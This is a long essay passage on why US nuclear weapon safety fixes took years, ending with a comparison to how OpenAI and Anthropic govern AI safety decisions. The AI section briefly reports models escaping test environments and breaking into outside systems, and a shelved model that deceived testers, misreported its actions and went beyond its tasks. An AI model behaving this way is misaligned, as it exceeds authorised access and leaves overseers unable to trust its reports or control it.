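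He doubted that fire-resistant pits were worth installing. Such a pit can hold molten plutonium for several hours in a jet fuel fire, at about 1,000 °C. It may fail if a crash punctures it or if it is exposed to burning rocket propellant, which can reach 2,000 °C, and it is useless if the explosive around it detonates. Five types of bomb and cruise missile warhead already had ENDS and IHE but lacked the pits, and the factory would have had to take apart many weapons to install them.

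Kidder proposed changing how the military used these weapons instead. In peacetime, he argued, the government should prohibit:

- flying the warheads from place to place;
- keeping them on aircraft close to runways in use;
- refueling an aircraft or starting its engines with the weapons aboard.

He noted that 84 percent of the listed accidents involved aircraft. The rules needed no nuclear tests and could take effect almost at once.

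But they would have had a military drawback, because they would have ended ground alert as SAC practiced it. Bush ended bomber alert two months later. Nothing suggests that Kidder's proposal influenced him, but the decision provided much of the protection that Kidder wanted.

Peacetime rules would also lapse in a crisis, which is why the panel objected to keeping unsafe weapons in reserve. This objection is less serious for Kidder's proposal, because his bombs would already have had ENDS and IHE and would have lacked only the extra protection against melting plutonium.

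Kidder did not think rules were enough for submarine missiles. By the time he wrote, the Navy had followed the panel's suggestion and begun attaching Trident II warheads only after the missile was in its launch tube. He considered this a significant improvement, but wrote that it did not make up for the lack of IHE. He suggested replacing the W88 with a smaller number of W87 warheads from the Air Force's MX missile, or rebuilding it with the nuclear parts of the W89. He thought the rebuild would take one or two nuclear tests, depending on whether Rocky Flats reopened. He also wanted the safer propellant in the missile's third stage.

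Kidder criticized the panel for largely overlooking the W76, an older submarine warhead with the same combination of conventional explosive and nearby propellant. The Navy had far more W76s than W88s. However, the official list of accidents included none involving a submarine missile.

The remedies protect against different accidents, and none of them covers everything:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
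|---|---|---|
| ENDS | Stray electricity arming the warhead | Fire or impact setting off the explosive |
| IHE | Fire or impact setting off the explosive | Plutonium escaping in a fire |
| Fire-resistant pit | Plutonium escaping in a jet fuel fire | Release after a puncture, a propellant fire or an explosion |
| Class 1.3 propellant in the third stage | That motor detonating beside the warheads | A propellant fire, or detonation of the other stages |
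| Attaching warheads after loading | A loading accident that detonates the motor beside the warheads | Accidents after the warheads are attached |
| Kidder's limits on aircraft | Many peacetime crashes and fires with weapons aboard | Accidents after crews load aircraft in a crisis |

The safer propellant could still burn, as a rocket accident in September 1990 showed. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, part of a Titan 4 motor containing 270,000 pounds of propellant that could not detonate fell about 100 feet and caught fire. The motor carried no nuclear weapon, but a similar fire around a warhead could have released plutonium.

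Kidder's rules were probably a better choice than the fire-resistant pit. They kept weapons away from most of the fires that the pit was meant to survive and reduced the number of crashes in which it might fail. Changing the W88 loading procedure was clearly worth doing, because it ruled out the accident the panel had described in most detail and did not reduce the missile's range or number of warheads. It also made the Navy's choice of explosive easier to defend than in 1983, when crews were loading missiles with the warheads attached.

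### The W88 after the panel

The government kept the W88's conventional explosive and the D5's propellant. By December 2012, when AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists held their *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013), every American nuclear weapon had ENDS and every weapon carried by aircraft had IHE. This met two of the Drell panel's goals, although only one type of bomb and one missile warhead had fire-resistant pits. The W88 and W76 still had conventional explosive, and all three stages of the D5 still used class 1.1 propellant. Replacing that propellant throughout the missile would have reduced its range by 8 percent.

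The Navy had refused IHE when the government refurbished the W76. It argued, much as officials had in 1983, that its warheads faced fewer dangers than Air Force bombs during assembly, transport, loading and patrol. According to AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, the workshop's participants were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads. Several thought measures outside the nuclear package deserved more attention because the government could adopt them sooner and without raising doubts about reliability.

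In 2012 the government began an upgrade of the W88 called Alteration 370. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear package, the original plan was to replace the warhead's arming and firing system and add a connector that protects against lightning. In June 2014 the Nuclear Weapons Council was considering replacing the explosive too. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's missile program, called replacing the explosive a "practical mitigation strategy" to keep the warhead in service into the late 2030s, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Weapons Council Debating Expanding Scope of W88 Alt 370* (2014).

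The council approved the change. Its chairman, Frank Kendall, told senators that the main reason was a "problem" with the warhead, as Jacobson (2015) reported in *‘Problem’ With High Explosive Driving W88 Warhead CHE Refresh*. Officials have since referred publicly to aging. The trouble may have been with reliability more than safety. Kidder had written that aging mostly harms a warhead's reliability, citing the Poseidon missile's W68, whose explosive deteriorated so badly that the factory had to rebuild every one. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *W88 Alteration 370 (Maintaining the Stockpile)* also lists better nuclear safety as a reason for the work.

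The new explosive is also conventional high explosive, not insensitive high explosive (IHE). The government was already opening every W88, but Kidder had warned that putting IHE into a warhead designed without it amounts to an essentially new design, which would need several nuclear tests to prove it. In 1983 the Navy could have had IHE by giving up some range, some yield or one warhead per missile. By 2015 it would also have needed a new warhead that could not be tested at full power, because the United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

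The decision postponed one possible way to adopt IHE. Officials were planning an "interoperable" warhead for both land and submarine missiles, and they aimed at the time to use IHE in all such major programs. The extra work on the W88 delayed the Navy's part of this warhead until 2035, according to *As NNSA Steadies LEP Workload, FPU on Navy Portion of Interoperable Warhead* (Jacobson, 2015).

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program, claims in *W88 Alteration 370 Program* (2023) that the upgraded W88 meets modern safety standards. NNSA also states there that the Pantex plant makes conventional explosive for the program. A warhead with conventional explosive can meet the numerical standards because they limit the chance of a nuclear detonation. In 2012 there was still no such limit for scattering plutonium, the danger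 that IHE mainly reduces.

Pantex finished the first production unit in July 2021 and the last in November 2025, and NNSA (2025) announced the completion on 16 December. Pantex will continue to make some W88s and parts to replace those that inspectors take apart. Sandia National Laboratories' *As W88 production ends, Sandia looks to next phase* describes the program as having moved to long-term sustainment, which includes annual assessments and checking that the warhead will work with the next version of the missile. NNSA expects to produce the first W93, a new submarine warhead, in the early to mid-2030s.

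## Why it took sixteen years

Some safety changes took months and others took more than a decade, although the same few organizations were responsible for nearly all of them. For the weapons on Fowler's list, the times below are counted from his November 1974 letter.

| Case | Who could decide | Who paid | Main objection | What changed the decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses for the W72 | AEC | AEC | None recorded | A burned circuit board | Short; the W72 was still in production |
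| Civilian transport of weapons | ERDA | ERDA | None recorded | A study comparing possible measures | At most four years |
| ENDS in new bombs | AEC and its successors, under Pentagon requirements | The same agencies | Cost | Walske's limits and Sandia's control of the design | About five years |
| Override switch on the B61-5 | Air Force and Secretary of Defense | No new hardware needed | Readiness | Nothing; the F-4 was losing its nuclear role | Never settled |
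| B61-1 rebuild | Both departments | Mainly the Energy Department | Factory space | SAC's plans for its bombers | 11 years to the first delivery |
| B28 kit | Both departments | Energy Department | Cost, and a replacement was expected | New funding and a ban on unmodified bombs on alert | About 14 years |
| B53 kit | Both departments | Energy Department | None recorded | The Air Force wanted the bomb back | 14 years, but only 20 months of work |
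| W69 on alert | Secretary of Defense | No new hardware needed | Military need, and a replacement was expected | The directors' testimony and press coverage | Almost 16 years |
| W88 loading procedure | Navy | Probably the Navy | None recorded | The Drell panel's report | About seven months |
| IHE in the W88 | Navy and both departments | Energy Department | Range and number of warheads | Nothing | Never adopted |

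### Divided authority and separate budgets

A retrofit required agreement between the civilian agency and the service that held the weapon, and either could stall it. If this caused the delay, changes that one organization could make alone should have come quickly, and mostly they did. ERDA stopped flying its own weapons without seeking anyone else's approval, and the Navy changed its loading procedure soon after the Drell panel suggested it.

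The B53 counts against this explanation, because its kit depended on the same two departments as the B28's but took less than two years. Divided authority made delay easy, but the departments could still act quickly when the military wanted the result.

It also does not explain why the old weapons stayed on alert while officials argued about kits. The Secretary of Defense could have taken them off alert at any time, as Cheney eventually did with the SRAM.

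Moe, who led the 1988 review of weapon safety, partly blames the abolition of the AEC, which took effect two months after the Fowler letter. He recalls that the AEC stood up to the military, as it had over coded locks, and that ERDA never had the same strength. The change may have mattered later, but Graves was an AEC official when he heard Fowler and Peurifoy's briefing in April 1974, and he did nothing about it.

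Stevens thought the civilian agency could best change military practice by changing its own practice and encouraging the Pentagon to copy it. Air transport is a discouraging example, because military aircraft were still flying weapons around the country a decade after the civilian agency stopped its own flights.

### Self-protection and secrecy

Several people had reasons to avoid the subject. Cook and Narath had worried about Sandia's reputation, and Cotter had taken the Fowler letter as an insult. Secrecy shielded them from outside questions and kept information from the engineers. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy learned in the mid-1970s that the services had stopped telling him about nuclear weapon accidents.

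The SRAM fits this explanation best, because Cheney took it off alert only after the laboratory directors had testified in public.

But the laboratories had admitted mistakes before. By Stevens's count, the W72 was at least the fifth case in which they reported a safety fault in their own designs, even when this could take weapons out of use. Sandia's earlier cases included switches in the B27 and B39 bombs. Each of those reports concerned one type of weapon, but in 1974 Fowler said that every existing aircraft weapon fell short. That was a much more embarrassing admission, so the earlier cases weaken the explanation but don't disprove it.

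Secrecy probably prolonged the delay more than it caused it. The B61-1 and B53 programs went ahead in secret, without public pressure. By 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed better safety in principle, so nobody had to defend the old claim that the weapons were good enough, yet funding for the B28 kit still ran out.

### Habits of thought

The political scientist Scott Sagan offers a less suspicious explanation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used accidents and close calls in US nuclear forces to test two theories. The optimistic theory is that good design, backup systems and strict discipline can make a dangerous technology very safe. The pessimistic theory, which Sagan found more convincing, is that complex systems will eventually have serious accidents. He also argued that organizations learn poorly from near misses because the evidence is ambiguous, people fear blame, and secrecy keeps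 the facts from those who need them.

Lynn Eden of Stanford University studied a different failure in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). For decades American war planners left fire out of their estimates of nuclear damage, although fire would often destroy more than blast. Eden argues that the planners had built their expertise and methods around blast, and came to regard fire as too unpredictable to calculate.

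Weaver, citing Sagan, names two main obstacles to safer weapons. One was the belief that safety features reduce reliability, and the other was overconfidence in existing designs and procedures. After the Palomares accident, the press quoted an assurance that the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely."

The Defense Department had not always asked for such long odds. According to Weaver, one of its early studies assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a limit of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs, but only one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Over sixteen years, the limit for atomic bombs would have allowed a chance of

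1 − (124/125)¹⁶ ≈ 12 percent.

An officer who had learned to think in these terms could sincerely have found Walske's limit of one in a million per accident excessive.

The Army's work on the Safeguard missile defense system closely resembles Eden's case. In 1972 its analysts estimated the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident at no more than one in 100,000. Stevens knew that they had used a computer program from a former Sandia reliability specialist, whose old group had dealt only with normal conditions. The analysts were using a method for weapons in working order to predict how one would behave in a crash. Harold Smith made a similar mistake about the B28 when he treated fire damage as a question of whether the bomb would still work.

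The planners in Eden's case ignored fire because they thought it was unpredictable. Sandia, by contrast, found that fire made circuits unpredictable and concluded that the hardware had to change. Barker was closer to Eden's planners when he insisted on numerical probabilities for the SRAM, although he had a good reason to want them.

Habits of thought explain the early resistance better than they explain the later delay. The Army's safety committee, advised by Don Lewis of Sandia, had unanimously found that the Safeguard design did not meet its standard. The services' engineers on the joint study of 1975–1976 also found the old weapons unpredictable. Sandia had largely won the technical argument among the engineers by 1976, but the Air Force did not finish modifying the B28s on alert until more than a decade later.

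The overconfidence has been hard to eliminate. In 2007, Air Force personnel mistakenly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. According to AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a workshop participant said five years later that officials had commonly called the system foolproof before the flight and were starting to use the word again.

### A falling risk

The delay may also have been partly reasonable. The official list has 31 accidents from 1950 to 1968 and only one, the Titan II explosion, from 1969 to 1990. The annual rate therefore fell from

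31 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.6 to 1 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.05,

or by about 97 percent. If each accident was as dangerous as before, the yearly risk of a nuclear detonation fell by the same proportion, without a single retrofit.

The real improvement was smaller, because many of the early accidents involved bombs with separate nuclear capsules and could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The list also leaves out the Grand Forks fire, because the flames did not reach the weapons. Still, an official in 1975 could fairly say that ending airborne alert had removed much of the danger.

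He could also say that many of the old weapons would soon be gone. This was a good argument about the B28 until the government canceled the B77 in December 1977, but a poor one after that. It was also a poor argument about the W69. Moe recalls the Air Force arguing, around the time of his review, that the few weapons without the new safety features would leave the inventory within months, but the official plan kept some W69s until 1998.

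Officials acted most decisively in 1990, when the danger was lowest, rather than in the 1970s, when many kinds of older weapon were on alert. This timing is also hard to explain if they were mainly weighing the danger. Moe suggests that resistance was heavier earlier because there were more weapons to fix, which would have made the work much more expensive and disruptive. By 1990 Cheney could take the last of the old weapons off alert with little military disadvantage.

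Divided authority explains the most cases, but only if we add that officials who could approve a change usually lost nothing by waiting. SAC got the retrofits it wanted, but it could keep using the B28 without one. Publicity then gave Cheney something to lose by waiting.

### Could the engineers have won sooner?

Moe admired Peurifoy but said decades later that the briefings, though frightening, did not make enough of how close the Goldsboro accident had come to disaster. He also recalled that Dick Brodie, a former fighter pilot, could tell a Pentagon audience much the same things as Moe and win its agreement, while Moe "just got chewed up and spit out."

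Peurifoy's successful briefing of Senator Glenn in 1989 partly supports Moe. In thirty minutes, Peurifoy used a picture of the Grand Forks fire, a display of the officials who had already heard the warning, and Moe's study. Moe recalled that when he later briefed Watkins, the Secretary's reaction was that scattered plutonium or a nuclear explosion would be "really embarrassing to the President." A burned circuit board was good evidence for an engineer, but Watkins seems to have responded to what an accident would mean for the President.

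Moe makes a more serious criticism, that the engineers took the problem to the wrong people. Instead of starting with Graves, he would have gone to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, or to its staff. Moe worked on nuclear weapons at the White House in the early 1970s and does not remember anyone from Sandia raising the problem with him. He thinks he would have passed it on to his superiors. The list of briefings at Sandia in Peurifoy's papers includes no elected official before January 1988, when two members of the House Armed Services Committee came.

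The Joint Committee could get weapons changed, as it did with coded locks, which Kennedy ordered about eighteen months after its members toured NATO bases. But those members had seen the problem firsthand, and Congress was already worried about allied access to American weapons. The engineers had less than three years after the Fowler letter to seek the committee's help before Congress abolished it in 1977. Going to Congress did not guarantee success either, since the B28 kit stalled despite Sparks's testimony in 1980.

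The biologist Matthew Meselson, who helped persuade President Nixon to renounce biological weapons in 1969, took the approach Moe recommends. In a 2019 interview he explained that he began by asking who could stop the program, decided that only the President could, and then tried to persuade the people who would advise him. But Meselson had advantages that Peurifoy lacked. He was an independent professor, one of those advisers, Henry Kissinger, had been his neighbor at Harvard, and the military had little attachment to biological weapons.

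He might instead have campaigned to keep the least safe weapons off alert. Fowler's request to limit alert missions needed no kits, but he presented it as a temporary measure, and Brodie's 1977 plan concentrated on retiring, replacing and modifying weapons. A sustained campaign would have removed the Pentagon's objections about factory space and new production. It would also have provoked SAC directly, so it might have failed sooner and more completely.

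Peurifoy told Schlosser many times that he regretted not having been braver. He had worked within the system and kept its secrets, but his career was still at risk. His wife, Barbara, believed he had worried about losing his job, and according to a note in his papers, he received a negative performance rating in 1989.

Resigning in the 1970s would probably have been a mistake. Peurifoy would have lost his security clearances and his sign-off on new weapons, which was his one means of insisting on ENDS. Moe doubts that a campaign from outside would have worked better. But Peurifoy could have stayed and, besides briefing generals, tried much earlier to reach members of Congress and White House staff who had clearances. That might have saved several years, particularly after the B77's cancellation left the Pentagon without a good answer on the B28.

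### Formal dissent before 1990

Sandia's advisers had no vote in the services' safety groups, so they had to persuade a voting member to adopt their objection as a minority opinion. According to Stevens, this worked better than the vote counts indicate. At least one military member joined the civilian member in about 30 percent of the minority opinions. This was usually the officer from Field Command, a joint military organization on the same base as Sandia, who could easily consult Sandia's engineers. Many important objections also began with one member but were later accepted by the majority, so they never appeared in the reports as dissent.

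Richard Shay's stand on the Polaris missile is the best example. The Navy proposed some immediate fixes, and the two military members who had supported Shay withdrew. He persisted, with help from Stevens. Stevens recognized the alloy in the shields around the launch circuits because he had once cut tubing made of it at an oil refinery. Sandia's metallurgists helped Shay show how easily someone could get through the shields. The AEC then arranged for him to brief Walske, and the Navy had to make the changes. In 1974 Shay received a pay raise, partly for this work.

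The civilian member's minority opinion on the SRAM had no such effect. A minority opinion recorded an objection, but someone still had to take it to an official who could order a change and was willing to listen. Shay reached such an official in Walske, but for years nobody got the warning about the SRAM past Wade and Barker.

The annual report to the President was another possible route. Stevens wrote the first drafts of Sandia's contribution for years, partly to make the laboratory's managers think about safety at least once a year. He later judged the effort a failure, except that it interested a few people. He also proposed that the laboratories and both departments combine their views in a single statement in presidential election years, but the idea got too little support.

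In 1989 Sandia's lawyers found that the laboratory had properly raised its concerns. This was a fair defense of Sandia, but it was also evidence that the channels for raising concerns were ineffective, since the W69 was still on alert. Sidney Drell told Congress in 1990 that people in the laboratories had tried to call attention to the problem, but "there was no effective way to pull that concern up to the top."

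### Formal dissent since 1990

In 1991 Defense Secretary Cheney and Energy Secretary Watkins signed a joint policy statement promising to evaluate each nuclear weapon's safety, security, control and effectiveness throughout its life. It called all four "of paramount importance." The statement, which Stevens reprints, has no timetable, no procedure for settling disagreements, and no guidance on what to do when safety and effectiveness conflict, the issue the two departments had been arguing about since 1974. Stevens notes that it carried out only half of the Drell panel's recommendation, which also called for a strategy to correct the existing stockpile.

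The Energy Department had no veto on the new weapon safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council, and both it and the Defense Department gradually sent more junior people to the meetings. In January 1994 Richard Hahn, one of the Energy Department's original members, wrote a minority opinion against a plan to merge the committee with another, which was justified as more efficient. The merger went ahead that summer. Stevens feared that safety would again come second to more urgent business.

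The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency that Congress created in 1988, had more success with the Energy Department's own rules. Brodie had proposed standards that would give credit both for preventing accidents and for limiting their effects. Energy Department headquarters and Sandia supported him, but the department's field offices, Los Alamos and Livermore did not, and one opponent said the proposal would "shut down" the weapons complex. By early 1993 the two sides were deadlocked. In Stevens's view, pressure from the board helped break the deadlock. The Energy Department issued new standards in 1995 and 1996, which also covered the scattering of plutonium. But the board oversees the department's facilities, not weapons in military hands, and Stevens wrote that the Pentagon's standards were still essentially those of 1960.

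The laboratory directors now have a stronger legal position. President Clinton began annual stockpile assessments in 1995, and the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003 made them compulsory. Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must assess the safety, reliability and performance of stockpiled weapons, and "red teams" of experts must challenge their work. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy may add comments but must send the directors' reports unchanged to the President, who must forward them to Congress. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 bars the President's representatives from punishing or restraining a director for giving Congress or the White House an individual view on the stockpile's safety.

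These rights would have been little help to Peurifoy in February 1974, because the annual report contains the director's judgment, and Sandia's top managers had just rejected his proposal. A red team might have supported the proposal, but only if its members agreed with him.

A director can still only advise on what happens to a weapon. The departments share responsibility for safety, and the Nuclear Weapons Council decides what goes into a major upgrade. According to AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, NNSA developed a way to keep a B61 from producing a nuclear yield even if its explosive went off at several points within 30 microseconds, and proposed including it in the bomb's upgrade. The council rejected the proposal. That decision may have been sensible, since some of the workshop's participants thought such an accident too unlikely to justify the feature.

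An engineer who disagrees with the director has fewer rights. The Energy Department has a procedure for differing professional opinions on technical safety questions, and its rules forbid retaliation against contractor employees who report a substantial danger to public safety through approved channels. The engineer must still keep classified details from anyone without a clearance. These rules partly protect the engineer's job, but they do not require the Pentagon to act on the warning.

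## Safety engineers' authority in AI programs

Companies that build advanced AI models also employ specialists to look for dangers in their own products. Safety staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test new models for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for signs that a model will deceive people or go beyond its instructions.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, according to *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News). Claude models also escaped test environments and got into outside organizations' systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

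Peurifoy could withhold his signature from a new weapon but could only advise on one already in service. Whether AI safety staff have more authority than he did depends on who can block a release, restrict a system in use, or take a concern beyond management.

### Blocking a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a new model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, top leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI (2025) told governments before an AI summit in Paris that the committee can delay a release.

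OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws, commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. This resembles the Walske standards, but most of OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities instead of setting probabilities. For example, a model reaches the highest level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment", so an engineer who disagrees has no fixed number to cite. Sandia's engineers could cite the probabilities in the Walske standards, although nobody could measure whether an old bomb met them.

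OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice helps its safety staff and resembles the burden of proof the Drell panel wanted for nuclear weapons. At OpenAI, however, crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards and does not automatically stop a release.

The people who apply these rules have also changed. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its work monitoring catastrophic risks to other groups. The work may have continued as before, but a separate team has a manager who can argue for that work.

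Anthropic gives one safety official more formal power. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and what to do next.

If both must agree, the officer has a power similar to Peurifoy's power to withhold his signature. But the policy does not specify what happens when they disagree, and an officer who can be overruled or replaced has much less power. Sandia would have faced the same problem if Peurifoy's superiors had wanted to release a weapon he refused to sign for.

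Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of these decisions afterward. But both must approve in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. This exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

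### Restricting a system in use

OpenAI and Anthropic run their main products on computers they control or rent, so they can add safeguards or cut off access without asking a customer to return anything.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy names a safety official who can order a model withdrawn. OpenAI has teams that investigate incidents and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain" them, but it does not say who decides to take a model offline. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably make that decision, since they decide on deployment plans.

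An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dealt with part of this problem. Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could install immediately, it would promptly reduce the risk in the meantime. Version 3.4 has no directly equivalent rule and relies more on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or dangerous.

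### Taking a concern past management

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can choose whether to report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to protect people who report, and it must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

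This procedure would not have helped Peurifoy much in 1974. He objected that the rules allowed dangerous weapons to stay in service, and Anthropic's procedure covers violations of its policy, not objections to it. Employees can still criticize the policy publicly, because Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns, but they must protect confidential information.

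At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full risk reports, and the company's other regular-clearance staff receive versions with a few passages removed. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full reports. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. These are reasonable concerns, but fewer people can now notice a mistake in the most sensitive passages.

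OpenAI has a separate policy for raising concerns, and its governance framework lists employee reports as one way to detect incidents. A dispute in October 2026 showed the risk for employees who talk to outsiders. OpenAI fired three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

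OpenAI disputed their explanation, and the public evidence does not show who was right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. He had a motive to say this, but their fear would be understandable even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nuclear program, 1974–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a release | Leadership decides; a board committee can delay | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust too | Sandia could refuse to sign for a new weapon |
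| Restrict a system in use | The company, with no named official | Presumably the same two officials | The Defense Department |
| Take a concern past management | A policy for raising concerns | Reports to executives or, in some cases, a director | Letters, briefings and minority opinions |

### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking with the user.

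Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain's role in announcing the decision does not show that Jain made it. News reports attribute the decision to the company, and under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership had the final say, subject to the board.

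It is also unclear whether the safety staff could have insisted on this result. The thresholds for losing control of a model mostly describe what it can do, such as evading monitoring. Jain's explanation concerned how the model behaved, including whether it stayed within its authorization. OpenAI may therefore have applied a standard beyond its written thresholds. If so, the leadership took the test results seriously without being required to, but could choose differently next time.

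The circumstances made this choice easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It had been under scrutiny since the Hugging Face breach, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just endorsed a call for slower development. Cheney took the SRAM off alert under somewhat similar conditions, when the press was paying attention and the missile mattered less than before.

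The episode is still good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercial release shortly before launch, but weaker evidence about models used internally. Israel National News quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A model that fails that bar can remain available to the company's own researchers, and the July breach began with models OpenAI was testing.

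### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes this promise, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026.

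Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

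Anthropic's reason is that stopping alone could make matters worse by leaving less careful companies in front. Let *r* be the chance that Anthropic's next model causes a catastrophe, and *d* the amount by which a pause would increase the chance that somebody else's does. If the two risks are small and separate, a pause makes the world safer only when

*r* > *d*.

Suppose that *r* is 1 in 1,000 and that the chance of a catastrophe caused by competitors is 1 in 100. If a pause made the competitors' risk one-tenth larger, *d* would be

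0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

which would cancel the entire benefit. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the argument can be right even if a company's own model is dangerous.

The weakness is that Anthropic must estimate *r* and *d* itself and has a commercial interest in a low *r* and a high *d*. Every competitor can make the same argument. The new commitments also do not cover a close race against careless companies, which is when a promise to stop would be hardest to keep and possibly most valuable. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

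SAC similarly defended bomber alert by pointing to the danger from its rival. Neither argument was foolish, but in both cases the organization that wanted to continue was also the main judge of the danger.

Anthropic's rules let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the Trust's consent. Apart from the Responsible Scaling Officer, safety staff had no formal power to keep the old pledge. The policy's changelog does not record how anyone voted or whether any safety staff objected.

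In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This may give it better information, but it does not give it a veto over most releases or over changes to the policy.

### Whistleblower and audit laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, made some company promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet this requirement. Companies still write and can amend their own frameworks, so the law mainly prevents them from quietly ignoring their current rules.

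The act also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. They do not have to prove that the company broke the law if they reasonably believe its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must provide a way to report anonymously within the company.

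An AI engineer in Peurifoy's position would therefore have a protected way to bypass management. The engineer might still struggle to show that a danger was "specific and substantial", as Fowler would have without an estimate of the risk. The act's special protection also covers only some employees, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists.

California's act does not require regular outside audits. Illinois HB 3506, introduced in 2025, combined whistleblower protection with a yearly audit by an outside firm. Such an audit can establish whether a company followed its own policy, but is less useful if the policy is too weak. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review of its procedures, which does not cover whether its decisions were right.

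The European Union's AI Act goes further on withdrawal by allowing the European Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the European market. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the act's accompanying code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions. European safety engineers cannot order a recall themselves, but they can report breaches of the act to the Commission, and EU whistleblower law protects people who do so.

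In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. No state official could have brought a comparable case against SAC over its bombs.

### The promised outside evaluators

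In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House agreement to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a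 removal was justified.

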